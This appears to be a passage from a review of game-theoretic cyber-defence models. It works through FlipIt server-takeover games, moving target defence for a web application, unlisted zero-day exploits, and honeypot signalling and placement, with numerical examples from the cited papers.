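The player with the higher cost always has a payoff of zero at equilibrium. If cleaning cost two days of control and breaking in cost one, the defender would clean every eight days and control the server a quarter of the time, but its cleaning costs would cancel out that gain. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that defenders should lower the cost of cleaning, for example by running servers as virtual machines, which are software copies of a computer that staff can rebuild quickly from a clean original. That advice is more reliable than the exact rates because a defender can lower its own cost without knowing the attacker's.

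### Being wrong about the attacker's cost

The defender's rate, 1/(2k1), again depends only on the attacker's payoffs. Suppose the defender cleans the server every four days because it believes a break-in costs the attacker two days, when it really costs one. Each break-in then gains the attacker more than it costs, so the attacker breaks in more often than the defender cleans. The attacker's payoff becomes 1 − α0/(2α1) − k1·α1, which is highest when α1 is the square root of α0/(2k1), about 0.35, or one break-in every 2.8 days. The defender holds the server only about 35 per cent of the time, and its payoff drops to about 0.10.

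If the defender had known the attacker's true cost, it could have announced a cleaning every two days, driven the attacker off and kept a payoff of about 0.5. By underestimating the attacker, it lost about 0.40. Overestimating the attacker loses 0.25, because a defender who cleans every two days against an attacker with the higher cost also gets 0.5 but could have had 0.75.

With these numbers, a defender who does not know which attacker it faces should clean every two days if the chance of facing the lower-cost attacker is above about 39 per cent, and every four days otherwise. Rates in between are no better, because they cost more than cleaning every four days and still do not deter the lower-cost attacker.

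### Attackers who can tell when they have lost control

In the basic game, players learn something only by moving, and Collins and colleagues object that this is unrealistic for both players. An attacker who has stolen a password can check at any time whether it still works. A defender who resets the password does not learn whether anyone had stolen it.

Van Dijk and colleagues study an attacker who, on each move, finds out exactly when the defender last moved. Regular cleaning fails against this attacker, who knows the whole schedule after one move and then breaks in immediately after every cleaning. In the running example, the defender holds the server almost none of the time and has a payoff of −0.25, and the attacker has a payoff of 0.5. To deter this attacker with a regular schedule, the defender has to clean every two days instead of every four.

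The defender can instead clean at unpredictable times. If the chance of a cleaning is the same at every moment, however long ago the last one was, knowing when the last cleaning was doesn't help the attacker. The defender can then drive the attacker away by cleaning every two days on average, with a payoff of 0.5, the same as with the fast regular schedule.

Van Dijk and colleagues improved on this in simulations by having the defender wait a fixed time and then a random time after each cleaning, which avoids two cleanings close together. They simulated 100,000 time steps per game, averaged ten games for each setting and searched for the best combination of fixed and random waits. When the attacker's cost was twice the defender's, the defender's payoff rose from 0.50 to 0.72. Across the costs they tried, the payoff improved by 15 to 140 per cent. They don't know whether a better schedule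 exists.

Regular intervals are best against an attacker who gets no such feedback. A break-in at an arbitrary time is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one, so uneven gaps give the attacker more control for the same number of cleanings. Whether a regular or a random schedule is better therefore depends on what the attacker can observe, which the defender may not know either.

### Several machines, slow leaks and insiders

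*FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extends the game to several resources, such as a company's servers, and considers two rules for when the attacker has won. Under one, the attacker must hold every resource, and under the other, any single one is enough. If a defender holds each of two servers 75 per cent of the time and the attacks on them are independent, it is safe about 94 per cent of the time under the first rule and 56 per cent under the second. A defender would probably clean its servers at different rates under the two rules, so these figures only illustrate how much the rule matters.

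*FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) summarises later versions of FlipIt, which set a threshold for the number of resources an attacker needs, limit how often players can move, or give the resources different costs. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) gives both sides a fixed budget to spread over several machines, and lets the attacker see what the defender does while staying hidden.

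*QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019) describes a variant called FlipLeakage, in which information leaks out gradually and the attacker gains ownership gradually rather than all at once. This helps the defender, who can clean less often. Suppose that in the running example an intruder needs a full day inside the server before access is worth anything. A defender on a regular schedule would then drive off an attacker without feedback by cleaning every 5.8 days instead of every four.

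Insiders help the attacker. In one model that Collins and colleagues describe, the defender first chooses its defences, then an insider offers to sell information, and the attacker accepts or refuses before deciding how to attack. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) models insiders with a Bayesian game that adds the insider's preferences to the regular-interval game above.

The running example shows why a defender might want probabilities here. If a stolen password halves the cost of a break-in from two days to one, the defender faces the two possible attackers of the previous calculation, and should clean every two days once it thinks the chance of a sale is above 39 per cent. The defender can apply this rule without knowing who the insider is, but it needs to know how much the password would save the attacker, and the 39 per cent threshold holds only for these costs.

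### Learning from an opponent who never changes

Some researchers have replaced one of the players in FlipIt with a person or a learning program. Oakley and Oprea cite three studies in which people defended against a computer that attacked at regular intervals. That design can test whether a person finds a good reply to a fixed schedule, but not whether the two sides would settle at the equilibrium, because the computer doesn't respond.

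Oakley and Oprea's program, QFlip, uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and increasingly picks those that earned higher rewards. At each time step, QFlip either moves or waits. It keeps a table of how well each choice has done, given the time since its own last move, the time since the opponent's last known move, or both. It earns a reward when a move takes control, and loses the cost of the move if it already had control.

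Against an opponent who moved every 50 steps, with a cost of 25 steps per move, the best possible payoff was 0.48. QFlip came close to that after as few as 8,000 steps, or 64,000 when it experimented a lot. The opponent moves 160 times in 8,000 steps. An attacker who came back once a week would take about three years to make that many moves, and the program would be losing control of the server while it learned.

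QFlip took longer to learn against opponents with random timing. When the gaps between their moves averaged 100 steps, QFlip played nearly optimally after 16,000 steps if each move deducted little from its score, but the runs with large deductions lasted up to 4.1 million steps. The most general version, which tracks both times, took ten million steps to come within 0.01 of a version that tracked only the more useful one.

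Oakley and Oprea compared QFlip with Greedy, an earlier strategy that looks one move ahead and has to know the probability distribution of the opponent's moves. Against the regular opponent, QFlip did 5 to 50 per cent better than Greedy for most move costs, partly because Greedy sometimes gave up when it shouldn't have. Against an opponent whose gaps between moves varied evenly within a range, QFlip did 15 per cent better.

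QFlip had some prior knowledge of the opponent's strategy in the simulations, although Oakley and Oprea present it as needing none. The program uses the average time between the opponent's moves to set its rewards and to decide whether to play at all. It could estimate this average by making a few moves first, but in the experiments Oakley and Oprea calculated it from the opponent's true settings. Each time QFlip moves, it also receives the exact time of the opponent's last move, which a defender could learn only if each cleaning turned up good forensic evidence.

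Greige and Chin (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in FlipIt*, replaced the table with a neural network and extended the game to several attackers. Their program earned one point for each step in control and lost four for each move. It reached the maximum score against an attacker who moved every 50 steps. This is easier than it would be on a real network, because the rules award ties to the defender, so a defender who moves at exactly the same moments as the attacker never loses control. Greige and Chin suggest making the game more realistic by adding an action that only checks who has control and deducts fewer points than a move, and by letting moves sometimes fail.

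### An intruder already on the network

FlipIt treats a break-in as a single event. After the first break-in, a real intruder often has to work through several machines before reaching anything valuable. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, the 2026 paper that varies what an attacker knows about the defences, starts with the attacker already somewhere on the network. The defender treats every machine except the final targets as equally likely to be the attacker's location.

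The defender returns at random times to choose which machines to protect, and the attacker advances between visits. If the attacker makes on average λ steps a day and the defender returns λD times a day, the attacker completes at least *n* steps before the next visit with probability (λ/(λ + λD))ⁿ. An attacker who averages three steps per visit has a 56 per cent chance of advancing at least two machines before the next visit and a 32 per cent chance of advancing at least four.

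The paper's example has two short routes to the target and one long one. An undetected attacker succeeds 80 per cent of the time on a short route and 35 per cent on the long one. The defender can protect one of the four machines. If the attacker learns which one, it takes an unprotected short route and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If it thinks each machine is equally likely to be protected, the paper puts its average success rate at 60 per cent.

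The paper allows the defender only fixed placements, on the grounds that security teams find random ones hard to carry out. In this example, though, random placement would halve the attacker's best success rate compared with a fixed placement, without any deception. If the defender protected one of the two short routes at random, with equal chances, an attacker who knew those chances but not the day's choice would succeed at most 40 per cent of the time.

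The defender also never revises its guess about where the attacker is. The paper assumes that no alert reaches the defender before its next choice, for example because staff analyse the logs offline. Some networks work like this, but many defenders see alerts as they arrive, and neither this model nor basic FlipIt includes a way to use that information.

### Four needs and no model that meets them all

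Ten of the 26 papers on advanced persistent threats that Collins and colleagues reviewed use a version of FlipIt, more than any other type of game. Six use Bayesian games. They compared both types, and a rarer one with a separate game for each stage of an attack, against what a model of such threats should include.

| What a model needs | FlipIt | Bayesian games | One game per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
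| Hidden attacks and noisy evidence | Hidden attacks, no evidence | No, defender must see past actions | No |
| Links between machines | No | In some models | No |
| Distinct stages of an attack | No | No | Yes |
| Learning about the attacker | No | Yes, with few types | No |

They conclude that each need has been at least partly met by some model, but that no single model meets them all. They might have given FlipIt more credit for its versions with several machines, though those versions mostly count the machines the attacker holds and ignore how holding one helps the attacker reach the next.

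The strongest objection from Collins and colleagues is that stealthy attacks are incompatible with the usual assumption that the defender knows what the attacker can do. Van Dijk and colleagues had sketched a version of FlipIt in which the attacker uses either a published exploit or a zero-day, a vulnerability the defender doesn't yet know about, and the defender either patches or reinstalls. Patching doesn't remove an attacker who used a zero-day, so the attacker has a stronger move, but the defender still knows that the move exists.

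Collins and colleagues point to published data on exploit prices, which a defender could use to estimate k1 roughly. They also suggest adding noisy evidence, such as alerts, to FlipIt.

### FlipIt with noisy alerts

The simplest version needs two more numbers, the alert rates when the server is clean and when an intruder is inside. Suppose the attacker takes a random time, eight days on average, to get back in after each cleaning. A clean server gives a false alert every ten days on average, and a compromised one gives an alert every two days. Each cleaning is still as bad for the defender as losing one day of control.

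Four days after a cleaning, a defender without alerts would put the chance of an intruder at 39 per cent, while one who has had alerts switched on and seen none would put it at 23 per cent. If an alert then arrives, the second defender's estimate rises to 60 per cent. The model therefore has to track this probability and include a rule for when it is high enough to justify cleaning.

The simplest rule is to clean after every alert. Let *a* be the rate of break-ins, *f* the rate of false alerts and *h* the rate of alerts from an intruder. After each cleaning, the server stays clean for 1/(*a* + *f*) days on average. With probability *a*/(*a* + *f*), an intruder then holds it for an average of 1/*h* days. Subtracting one day for the cleaning from the clean days and dividing by the average time between cleanings gives a payoff of (1 − *a* − *f*)/(1 + *a*/*h*), which here is 0.62. The best fixed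 schedule, cleaning about every five days, gives 0.54.

The advantage disappears if false alerts come more often than about once in five days, because the defender then cleans too often. It also disappears if the intruder is quiet. With an alert only every ten days, a compromised server looks just like a clean one, and the payoff falls to 0.34, well below the payoff from ignoring the alerts.

A defender can measure the false alert rate from its own logs for periods when it is fairly sure nobody was inside. It can estimate how often it detects intrusions by hiring testers to break in, but a real intruder can choose to be quieter than the testers were. The model therefore has to let the attacker choose how much noise to make as well as when to break in. It also has to give quieter attacks a drawback, such as slower theft, because otherwise the attacker would always choose silence.

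The defender also needs a way to learn how often break-ins happen. Traces found during a cleaning would help, but the model has to allow for intruders who leave no traces and for cleanings that fail to remove the intruder. Greige and Chin's low-cost check would fit as a third option between waiting and cleaning.

Game theorists call this a partially observable stochastic game, and it is much harder to solve than the original. The attacker's best level of noise depends on how suspicious the defender already is, but the attacker usually can't see which alerts the defender has received. It has to estimate that suspicion while the defender estimates whether there is an attacker at all.

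## Changing configurations: moving target defence and attacks nobody has listed

A defender who cleans a server in FlipIt puts back the same software with the same weaknesses, so the attacker can return by the same route. Moving target defence changes the software. If a web application runs on one database today and another tomorrow, an attack prepared for the first may fail against the second. The defender has to decide how often to run each version, knowing that an attacker can watch for weeks and learn the pattern.

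### Four versions of one web application

Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) built a working application to study this choice in *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*. Their software converts the application's code between Python and PHP, and its database between MySQL and PostgreSQL, which gives four configurations. In their Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a probability of using each one. Researchers had already solved such games to schedule patrols, but their methods ignored the cost of switching between actions.

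The model has three types of attacker.

| Attacker | Skills, out of 10 | Assumed probability | Attacks available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script kiddie (an unskilled attacker) | PHP 4, MySQL 4 | 0.15 | 34 |
| Database hacker | MySQL 10, PostgreSQL 8 | 0.35 | 269 |
| Mainstream hacker | Python 4, PHP 6, MySQL 5 | 0.50 | 48 |

The attacks come from entries for January 2013 to August 2016 in the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws. The payoffs come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates how severe each flaw is. When an attack succeeds, the defender loses the flaw's impact score and the attacker gains its base score, which combines impact with ease of attack. The system's administrators set the switching costs on a scale of 0 to 10: 2 for changing the language, 5 or 6 for changing the database, and 9 or 10 for changing both.

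The optimisation has four parts:

1. Choose a probability for each configuration.
2. For each type of attacker, find the attack with the highest average gain under those probabilities.
3. Average the defender's losses from the three chosen attacks, weighted by how likely each type is.
4. Add the average switching cost, multiplied by a weight α that reflects how much the defender cares about it.

The solver looks for the probabilities that make this total smallest. Checking every combination of the attackers' responses would take about 440,000 linear programs, so Sengupta and colleagues instead give each attack a yes-or-no variable, which can be yes only if no other attack on that attacker's list has a higher payoff. Each configuration is drawn independently, so the chance of moving from one to another is the product of their probabilities. These products make the problem much harder, so the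 solver approximates them.

Earlier systems ran every configuration equally often, which loses an average of 5 a period against these attackers. The computed strategy runs only the two PostgreSQL configurations, each half the time, and loses an average of 3.25. Its average switching cost, based on the administrators' figures, is also lower, at 1 a period compared with 4.25 for the equal mix.

The approximation can make the solver choose a worse mix, though. When Sengupta and colleagues raised the cost of switching between the two PostgreSQL versions from 2 to 10, the solver moved to the equal mix once α reached 0.4. By the exact formula, the equal mix has a higher average switching cost (5.25 against 5) and a higher security loss (5 against 3.25).

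The same program can rank which flaws to fix first. Sengupta and colleagues removed each flaw in turn and solved the game again. With α at 0.2, fixing the most damaging flaw cuts the total loss from 3.45 to about 2.44, and fixing the best pair cuts it to 1.97. Finding that pair took seven hours, and finding the best three would mean solving 3.9 million games. In small examples, the best larger set of fixes did not always include the best smaller set.

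### When the attacker probabilities are wrong

Sengupta and colleagues call it a strong assumption that an expert can specify the probability of each attacker type. To test it, they varied the true probability of each type from zero to double the assumed value, in steps of 10 per cent, and adjusted the probabilities of the other two types to compensate. They compared the loss from the original strategy with the loss from the best strategy for the true probabilities.

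Across the 60 cases, the original strategy lost on average 6 per cent more than the best one, while the equal mix lost 88 per cent more. Errors in the probability of the database hacker or the mainstream hacker made no difference, because each chose the same attack whatever that probability was. Underestimating the probability of the script kiddie mattered a great deal, and in the worst case the original strategy lost more than three times as much as the best one.

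These tests only shift weight among three attackers with fixed lists of attacks, so they don't cover a fourth attacker or an attack missing from every list.

### What a CVSS score measures

The model uses version 2 of CVSS, which scores exploitability and impact separately. Exploitability depends on whether an attacker can attack over the internet or needs physical access, how complicated the attack is, and how many times the attacker must log in. Impact depends on whether the attacker can read data (confidentiality), change it (integrity), or shut the system down (availability).

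Sengupta and colleagues appear to have misread the exploitability score. They describe a higher score as a tougher attack, and let each attacker type use only attacks that score no higher than its skill. But by their own definitions, attacks that work over the internet and need no account score higher. As written, the rule limits the script kiddie to the flaws that are hardest to exploit and reserves the easiest for experts. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense* (Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the work, repeats the rule. If the experiments followed it, corrected attack lists could easily favour a different mix of configurations.

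Even when read correctly, CVSS is a weak measure of what an attacker gains. The impact formula gives equal weight to three kinds of harm, so a flaw that exposes an entire database and one that only shuts it down both get an impact score of 6.9. A thief who sells data would value the first far more, while an extortionist might prefer the second. The score also doesn't account for what data a particular company holds or the attacker's risk of being caught. In this model, a flaw is worth the same to every attacker who can use it, so the three types differ only in what they can do.

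Still, Collins and colleagues praise the use of CVSS with some reason. Unlike the arbitrary numbers in the alarm game, the scores have a public source, and anyone can check or update them. They suit the defender's side of the table better, where a company can adjust them for the value of its own systems.

### Switching costs and learning

Drawing a new configuration independently each period causes frequent switching. A system that chooses between two versions with equal probability switches in half of all periods on average. It could still run each version half the time but switch in only one period in ten, which would cut the average switching cost by 80 per cent. However, an attacker who saw the current version would then predict the next period's version correctly nine times in ten.

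*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) includes this trade-off by letting the next draw depend on the current configuration. Attackers see the current configuration and know the probabilities for the next. The program learns its strategy in a simulator that returns the damage and switching cost of each move. The learned strategy did better than the equal mix in all four configurations, and better than the fixed 2016 strategy in the two configurations which that strategy uses. A learner that did not account for how attackers adapt did worse than the equal mix in one configuration, because the attackers changed their move each time it settled on a promising one.

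The simulator has to include the attackers, their lists of attacks and their payoffs. Sengupta and Kambhampati explain that learning against real attackers would take far more encounters than a defender could tolerate.

*Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2023) drops most of these requirements. Its simplest program, FPL-MTD, keeps a running estimate of the loss from each configuration. It adds random noise to the estimates, penalises configurations by the cost of switching to them, and runs the one that scores best. It needs neither attacker payoffs nor a list of vulnerabilities. A second program, FPL-MaxMin, does use a list of vulnerabilities and prepares for the worst attack on that list.

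They tested both against six kinds of attacker. On the data from the original web application, no method was best overall, and the fixed strategy did poorly because it switched about 500 times in 1,000 rounds. On 20 larger simulated problems, each with 500 to 800 vulnerabilities, both programs did about as well as the fixed strategy, which had full information. *Adaptive moving target defense in web applications and networks using factored MDP* (2025) also avoids the need for predefined attacker payoffs by including the attacker's responses in a model of the defender's decisions.

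FPL-MTD does need to observe the damage at the end of each round, so it would not update its estimates for an intruder who stays hidden for months, like those in FlipIt. Viswanathan and colleagues also acknowledge that no program can guarantee low regret against an attacker who reacts to earlier rounds, so the case for their programs depends on the simulations.

### How often to switch

Collins and colleagues divide the defender's decision into where, when and how to move, and judge that models of moving target defence answer these questions only in part. Most models give the share of time for each configuration, and those that track the current configuration also give the probability of each move. None of the solutions gives a rate of switching. Sengupta and Kambhampati, for instance, assume the defender switches at fixed intervals. The review also criticises these models for not updating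 their numbers as conditions change or learning from attackers over time.

The defender's losses depend on how often it runs each configuration. Suppose configuration A has a known exploit worth 8 to the attacker, B has one worth 4, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the defender runs A with probability *p*, the attacker gains 8*p* on average from the first exploit and 4(1 − *p*) from the second. The two are equal when *p* is 1/3, and the defender then loses 2.67 on average whichever exploit the attacker uses. If the defender always ran B, it would lose 4.

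That result assumes the attacker can't see which configuration is running. An attacker who checks and strikes before the next draw takes 8 when A is running and 4 when B is, an average of 5.33, so the defender would have done better to stay on B. If the attacker checks at a random moment and needs two days to strike, mixing beats staying on B only when the defender draws again at least every four days. If the attacker can also tell when a switch happens, the defender must draw at least every two days. The defender must also weigh the cost of each switch and needs some idea of how quickly attackers work.

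Viswanathan and colleagues cite separate research on when to switch configurations, and *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020) jointly models where and when to move. FlipIt models only timing, not which configuration to install. Sengupta and Kambhampati note that models with several stages, including the 2020 one, generally leave out uncertainty about who the attacker is.

### An exploit that is not on the list

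The cap of 2.67 holds whatever the attacker wants, because it uses only the defender's losses, but it requires a complete list of exploits. Suppose B also has a zero-day that causes a loss of 10. The attacker uses it whenever B is running, which is two-thirds of the time, so the defender loses 6.67 on average. A defender who knew about it would run A five-ninths of the time and lose 4.44.

| Share of time on A | Loss if the list is complete | Loss if B has an unlisted exploit worth 10 | Loss if A has one instead |
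|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 1/2 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 5/9 | 4.44 | 4.44 | 5.56 |

Adding probabilities over the listed attacks leaves the model misspecified, like the earlier one that allowed only for vandals and thieves. All three attackers in the web application model take their attacks from the public database, so the probability of an unpublished exploit is zero however the defender divides the probability among them. Sengupta and Kambhampati accurately describe their attacker types as "known-unknowns". Collins and colleagues accept the assumption where attackers are limited to published flaws, because commercial scanners can find those, but a skilled intruder can also use unpublished ones.

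The recommended mix for the web application switches between Python and PHP but always runs PostgreSQL, so an unlisted PostgreSQL exploit would work in every period. The mix also favours the software with the least damaging published flaws, but a product may have few published flaws because few people have looked for them.

A defender can partly fix this by adding a placeholder for an unlisted exploit to the game. The defender doesn't need to know how the exploit works, only which configurations it affects and how much damage it does. Suppose the defender thinks there is a chance *z* that B has an unlisted exploit worth 10. Running A a third of the time then loses 2.67 + 4*z* on average, while running it five-ninths of the time loses 4.44 whether or not the exploit exists. The second mix is better once *z* passes 44 per cent. The defender has to guess the placeholder's location, damage and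 probability, but can start from the history of flaws in each product.

If the defender can't guess even which configuration an unlisted attack would affect, and assumes damage of at most 10, the top of the CVSS scale, the best worst-case plan is to run A and B equally often. This keeps the average loss to 5 or less. So the equal mix that Sengupta and colleagues improved on has some merit when the list of attacks is unreliable.

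A defender can also handle unlisted attacks by learning from damage. In a zero-sum game without switching costs, the kind of program that Viswanathan and colleagues started from eventually holds the average loss to about 4.44 in this example without identifying the new exploit. The defender would suffer many successful attacks before then and would have to notice them. Noticing even one would suggest that an exploit is missing from the list, because a loss of 10 on B is larger than any listed exploit can cause.

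### Players who see different games

Game theorists have two frameworks for players who don't know all the available moves. One is the hypergame, which gives each player their own version of the game. Peter Bennett, a British operational researcher, developed the idea in the 1970s and applied it to military surprises such as the fall of France in 1940. In the example, the defender's version has two exploits and the attacker's has three. If the attacker also knows the defender's version, they can predict that the defender will run A a third of the time, and choose the zero-day.

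Keeping the exploit secret is worth 2.22 a period to the attacker, who gets 6.67 instead of 4.44. The defender would gain the same amount by learning of the exploit, even if it couldn't patch it. An ordinary Bayesian game would hide this difference, because its standard form assumes that all players have the same full list of possibilities in mind.

In games with unawareness, a player's understanding of the game can grow during play. Once the defender discovers the zero-day, it can solve a larger game that includes the exploit. An attacker who expects this may save the exploit for a more valuable target. A model with a fixed list of attacks can't represent this reason for waiting. Games with unawareness also distinguish a defender who wrongly judged an attack impossible from one who never thought of it, which look the same in a Bayesian model.

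Neither framework reveals what the defender is missing, because anyone who can write down the attacker's version of the game already knows about the exploit. The frameworks are therefore more useful for studying past incidents, or for exercises in which one team hides an exploit from another. Some versions let a player suspect that there are moves it can't describe, but to act on that suspicion the player has to guess their consequences, much like the placeholder above. When a new attack comes to light, one proposal is to assign it some probability and keep the relative odds of the old possibilities, but the proposal doesn't specify how much probability to assign.

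### Racing to find unknown flaws

Another approach models how quickly each side finds flaws. *Running with the Red Queen*, an announcement from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security published by the German science news service idw on 26 October 2026, describes such a model. It quotes Christoph Landolt, a doctoral researcher at the center, who says the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 high-impact vulnerabilities in open-source software within two days of its release in February. Any list of attacks drawn up before then would have left those out.

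*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, is mainly about how an AI company should release a model that can find vulnerabilities. In its game, a defender and an attacker race over a set of flaws that neither has found at the start. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. The defender has to find it, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker can also work backwards from a published patch to an exploit. Each step has some probability of success per round. If every step except shipping succeeds half the time, an attacker working alone on a flaw has an exploit after four rounds on average, and the defender ships a patch after seven.

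Landolt and colleagues find that giving both sides the same improved AI model doesn't help the defender and can make things worse, while giving it to defenders first does help. They used a panel of language models to estimate the AI capabilities, so the exact results depend on how good those estimates are.

The discovery rate is the useful idea for a defender choosing configurations. It describes how soon somebody will find the next flaw rather than which flaws exist, and a company could estimate it separately for each product from past discoveries. But the model sets the number of flaws in advance and lets the defender see the attacker's exact progress on each one. Landolt and colleagues deliberately gave the defender this information so that the benefit of early access couldn't come from hiding it. Against a real zero-day, the defender would not see the attacker's progress.

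## Honeypots and what the attacker believes

Defenders can rotate configurations to hide which software is currently running, or install honeypots to hide which machines are worth attacking. An attacker who sees a server has some idea of how common fakes are and looks for clues before attacking. Models of honeypots must therefore include what the attacker believes as well as what each side does.

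### How many fakes it takes

Suppose an attacker gains 10 from attacking a real machine and loses 30 from attacking a honeypot, which records the attacker's tools and may expose an exploit that took months to build. If a share *h* of the machines are honeypots, the average gain from attacking one at random is 10(1 − *h*) − 30*h*, which is zero when *h* is 25 per cent. A defender with 12 real machines would need four honeypots, assuming that an attacker who expects to gain nothing stays away.

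The 25 per cent comes from the same formula as the deterrent rate in the monitoring game, *g*/(*g* + *c*), so it depends entirely on the attacker's payoffs. An attacker who uses public tools from a rented server may lose only 1 by touching a honeypot. The share of honeypots would then have to be 91 per cent, or 120 honeypots for the same 12 machines.

The attacker can also test a machine before attacking it, for instance by checking whether its files and response times look artificial. Suppose the test flags 60 per cent of honeypots and, by mistake, 10 per cent of real machines. Among 1,000 machines with 250 honeypots, it gives these results:

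| | Honeypots | Real machines | Chance of a honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 75 | 67% |
| Not flagged | 100 | 675 | 13% |

The last column is calculated with Bayes' rule, which here means counting the honeypots within each row. The attacker attacks only the unflagged machines and gains about 4.8 per attack on average. To deter this attacker, the defender has to raise the chance that an unflagged machine is a honeypot back to 25 per cent, which requires honeypots to make up about 43 per cent of all machines. With 12 real machines, the defender now needs nine honeypots instead of four.

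The defender can reduce that number by making testing less rewarding for the attacker. If testing a machine takes 1 off the attacker's payoff, perhaps because probes set off alerts, a share of 38 per cent is enough. More realistic honeypots also reduce the number, since they lower the 60 per cent.

### Signals and commitment

The defender can also choose what the attacker sees. Game theorists call this a signalling game, in which one player knows a hidden fact and takes an action that the other player observes before responding. Collins and colleagues describe a model in which the defender advertises one configuration while running another. In a second model, the attacker sends the signal, and the defender must decide whether incoming traffic comes from an ordinary user or is part of a flood meant to overwhelm the network.

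The usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires each player to do the best they can at every point in the game, given their beliefs at that point. Those beliefs must also follow by Bayes' rule from the strategies the players actually use.

The second condition limits how far a defender can bluff. Suppose only 10 machines in 100 are honeypots, too few to deter anyone. The defender could give some real machines the signs that attackers associate with honeypots. If all 10 honeypots and 30 of the 90 real machines carry these signs, a quarter of the machines with the signs are honeypots, which is enough to deter the attacker. This protects 30 real machines, but the other 60 are plainly real and open to attack.

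But this isn't an equilibrium, because the defender would want to put the same signs on the remaining 60 machines too. The chance of a honeypot behind the signs would then fall to 10 per cent, and the attacker would ignore them. An attacker who expects this ignores the signs from the start. The partial bluff works only if the defender can commit to it, as in a Stackelberg game, and the attacker has reason to believe the defender will keep to 30.

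### A honeypot in the intruder's path

The calculations so far give the number of honeypots but not where to put them. Many of the honeypot models that Collins and colleagues reviewed deal with placement. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) models it as a game in which an intruder holds one machine in a network and wants to reach a target. At each stage, the intruder picks a route from any machine it holds, and the defender places one honeypot on one link. Crossing any link carries a penalty for the intruder, and the honeypot increases it. If the intruder hits the honeypot, it stops but keeps the machines taken so far, the defender gets an alert, and both sides choose again.

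In an example network of three machines, the intruder can go from the start to the target either in two steps through a middle machine or by a direct link. Under the paper's cost rule, each step costs 1 and the direct link costs 2. A honeypot raises these costs to 2 for the first step, 3 for the second and 6 for the direct link. The table gives the intruder's average total cost.

| Honeypot on | Route through the middle | Direct link |
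|---|---|---|
| First step | 4.67 | 2 |
| Second step | 4 | 2 |
| Direct link | 2 | 6 |

The 4.67 is 2 for the first step plus an average of 2.67 for finishing from the middle machine, after the defender has seen the alert and moved the honeypot. The defender does best by putting the honeypot on the first step 60 per cent of the time and on the direct link 40 per cent. Both routes then cost the intruder 3.6 on average. If the honeypot never moved and the intruder knew where it was, the cost would be 2, the same as with no honeypot.

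With three machines, the defender can work out from an alert exactly which ones the intruder holds, but in a larger network it can't, because an intruder caught leaving the third machine may or may not have taken the second on the way. The defender therefore needs a probability for every set of machines the intruder might hold, and has to revise those probabilities after each alert.

This makes the model a partially observable stochastic game, like FlipIt with noisy alerts. The situation changes partly by chance, and at least one player sees only part of it. These games are extremely hard to solve when neither side sees everything, because each player has to consider what the other believes, what the other thinks the first believes, and so on. In the doctoral thesis *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability*, Horák notes that an early exact method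 could look only about four moves ahead even in a trivially small game. By comparison, some real intrusions have gone unnoticed for years.

Horák and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the intruder sees everything except the honeypot's current location. The defender sees only whether the honeypot caught someone. Since the intruder already knows what the defender knows, the chain of beliefs about beliefs stops after one step. The assumption is also cautious. Because the game is zero-sum, a strategy that guarantees the defender a certain result against this intruder guarantees at least as much against one who knows less. But a defender who plans this way can't exploit an intruder's confusion. Horák acknowledges that in some games the only way to win is to reason about the opponent's uncertainty, and develops a separate model for when both sides have incomplete information.

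### Solving the game

The method looks for a function that gives, for every belief the defender might hold, the average cost the defender can impose on the intruder from then on. The program keeps a lower and an upper estimate of this function. Starting from the opening belief, it does the following:

1. Solve a linear program for the best current move on each side, using the estimates for everything that happens later.
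2. Follow the play to the next belief at which the two estimates differ most.
3. Tighten both estimates there and on the way back.
4. Repeat until the estimates at the opening belief are within a chosen distance of each other, 0.1 in these experiments.

The main obstacle is the number of beliefs to keep track of. A network of 17 machines has 32,769 possible situations, and a full belief assigns a probability to each one. Horák and colleagues replace this with 17 numbers, the chance that each machine is infected. This loses information. If two machines each have a 50 per cent chance of infection, the intruder might be certain to hold exactly one of them, or might hold either both or neither. The program lets the intruder choose whichever possibility is worst for the defender, so it never overestimates how well the defender can do.

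They tested the method on randomly generated networks. The older method, which keeps the full belief, ran out of memory on half of the networks with 11 machines. The new one solved networks of 17 machines using less than a gigabyte of memory. On networks of five to ten machines, where the older method still worked, the new method's loss in quality was at most about 1 per cent across 100 networks of each size. Horák points out in his thesis that compressing the beliefs removes any theoretical guarantee of near-optimal results, so this figure is evidence only for networks like those tested.

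A network of seventeen machines is the size of a small office's. In *Optimal Honeypot Allocation Using Core Attack Graph in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Nguemkam, Anwar and colleagues combine the same kind of algorithm with a reduced map of the network's attack routes, and report that this method handles larger networks without losing quality. Practical use would also require other changes. In Horák and colleagues' model, the defender never removes the intruder, who always reaches the target, and the honeypot only raises the cost of getting there. The model also assumes that every alert is genuine and that the costs of the links are known.

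Networks also change while the defender is calculating. When a machine leaves, a solver has to list the routes and placements again, rebuild the payoff table and find a new equilibrium. With 30 candidate links and up to three honeypots, there are more than 4,500 placements. Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (*Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, 2026) tried to avoid this recalculation by training language models on solved games. They built 270 games on networks of 8 to 25 machines and tested the models on 1,524 departures not in the training data.

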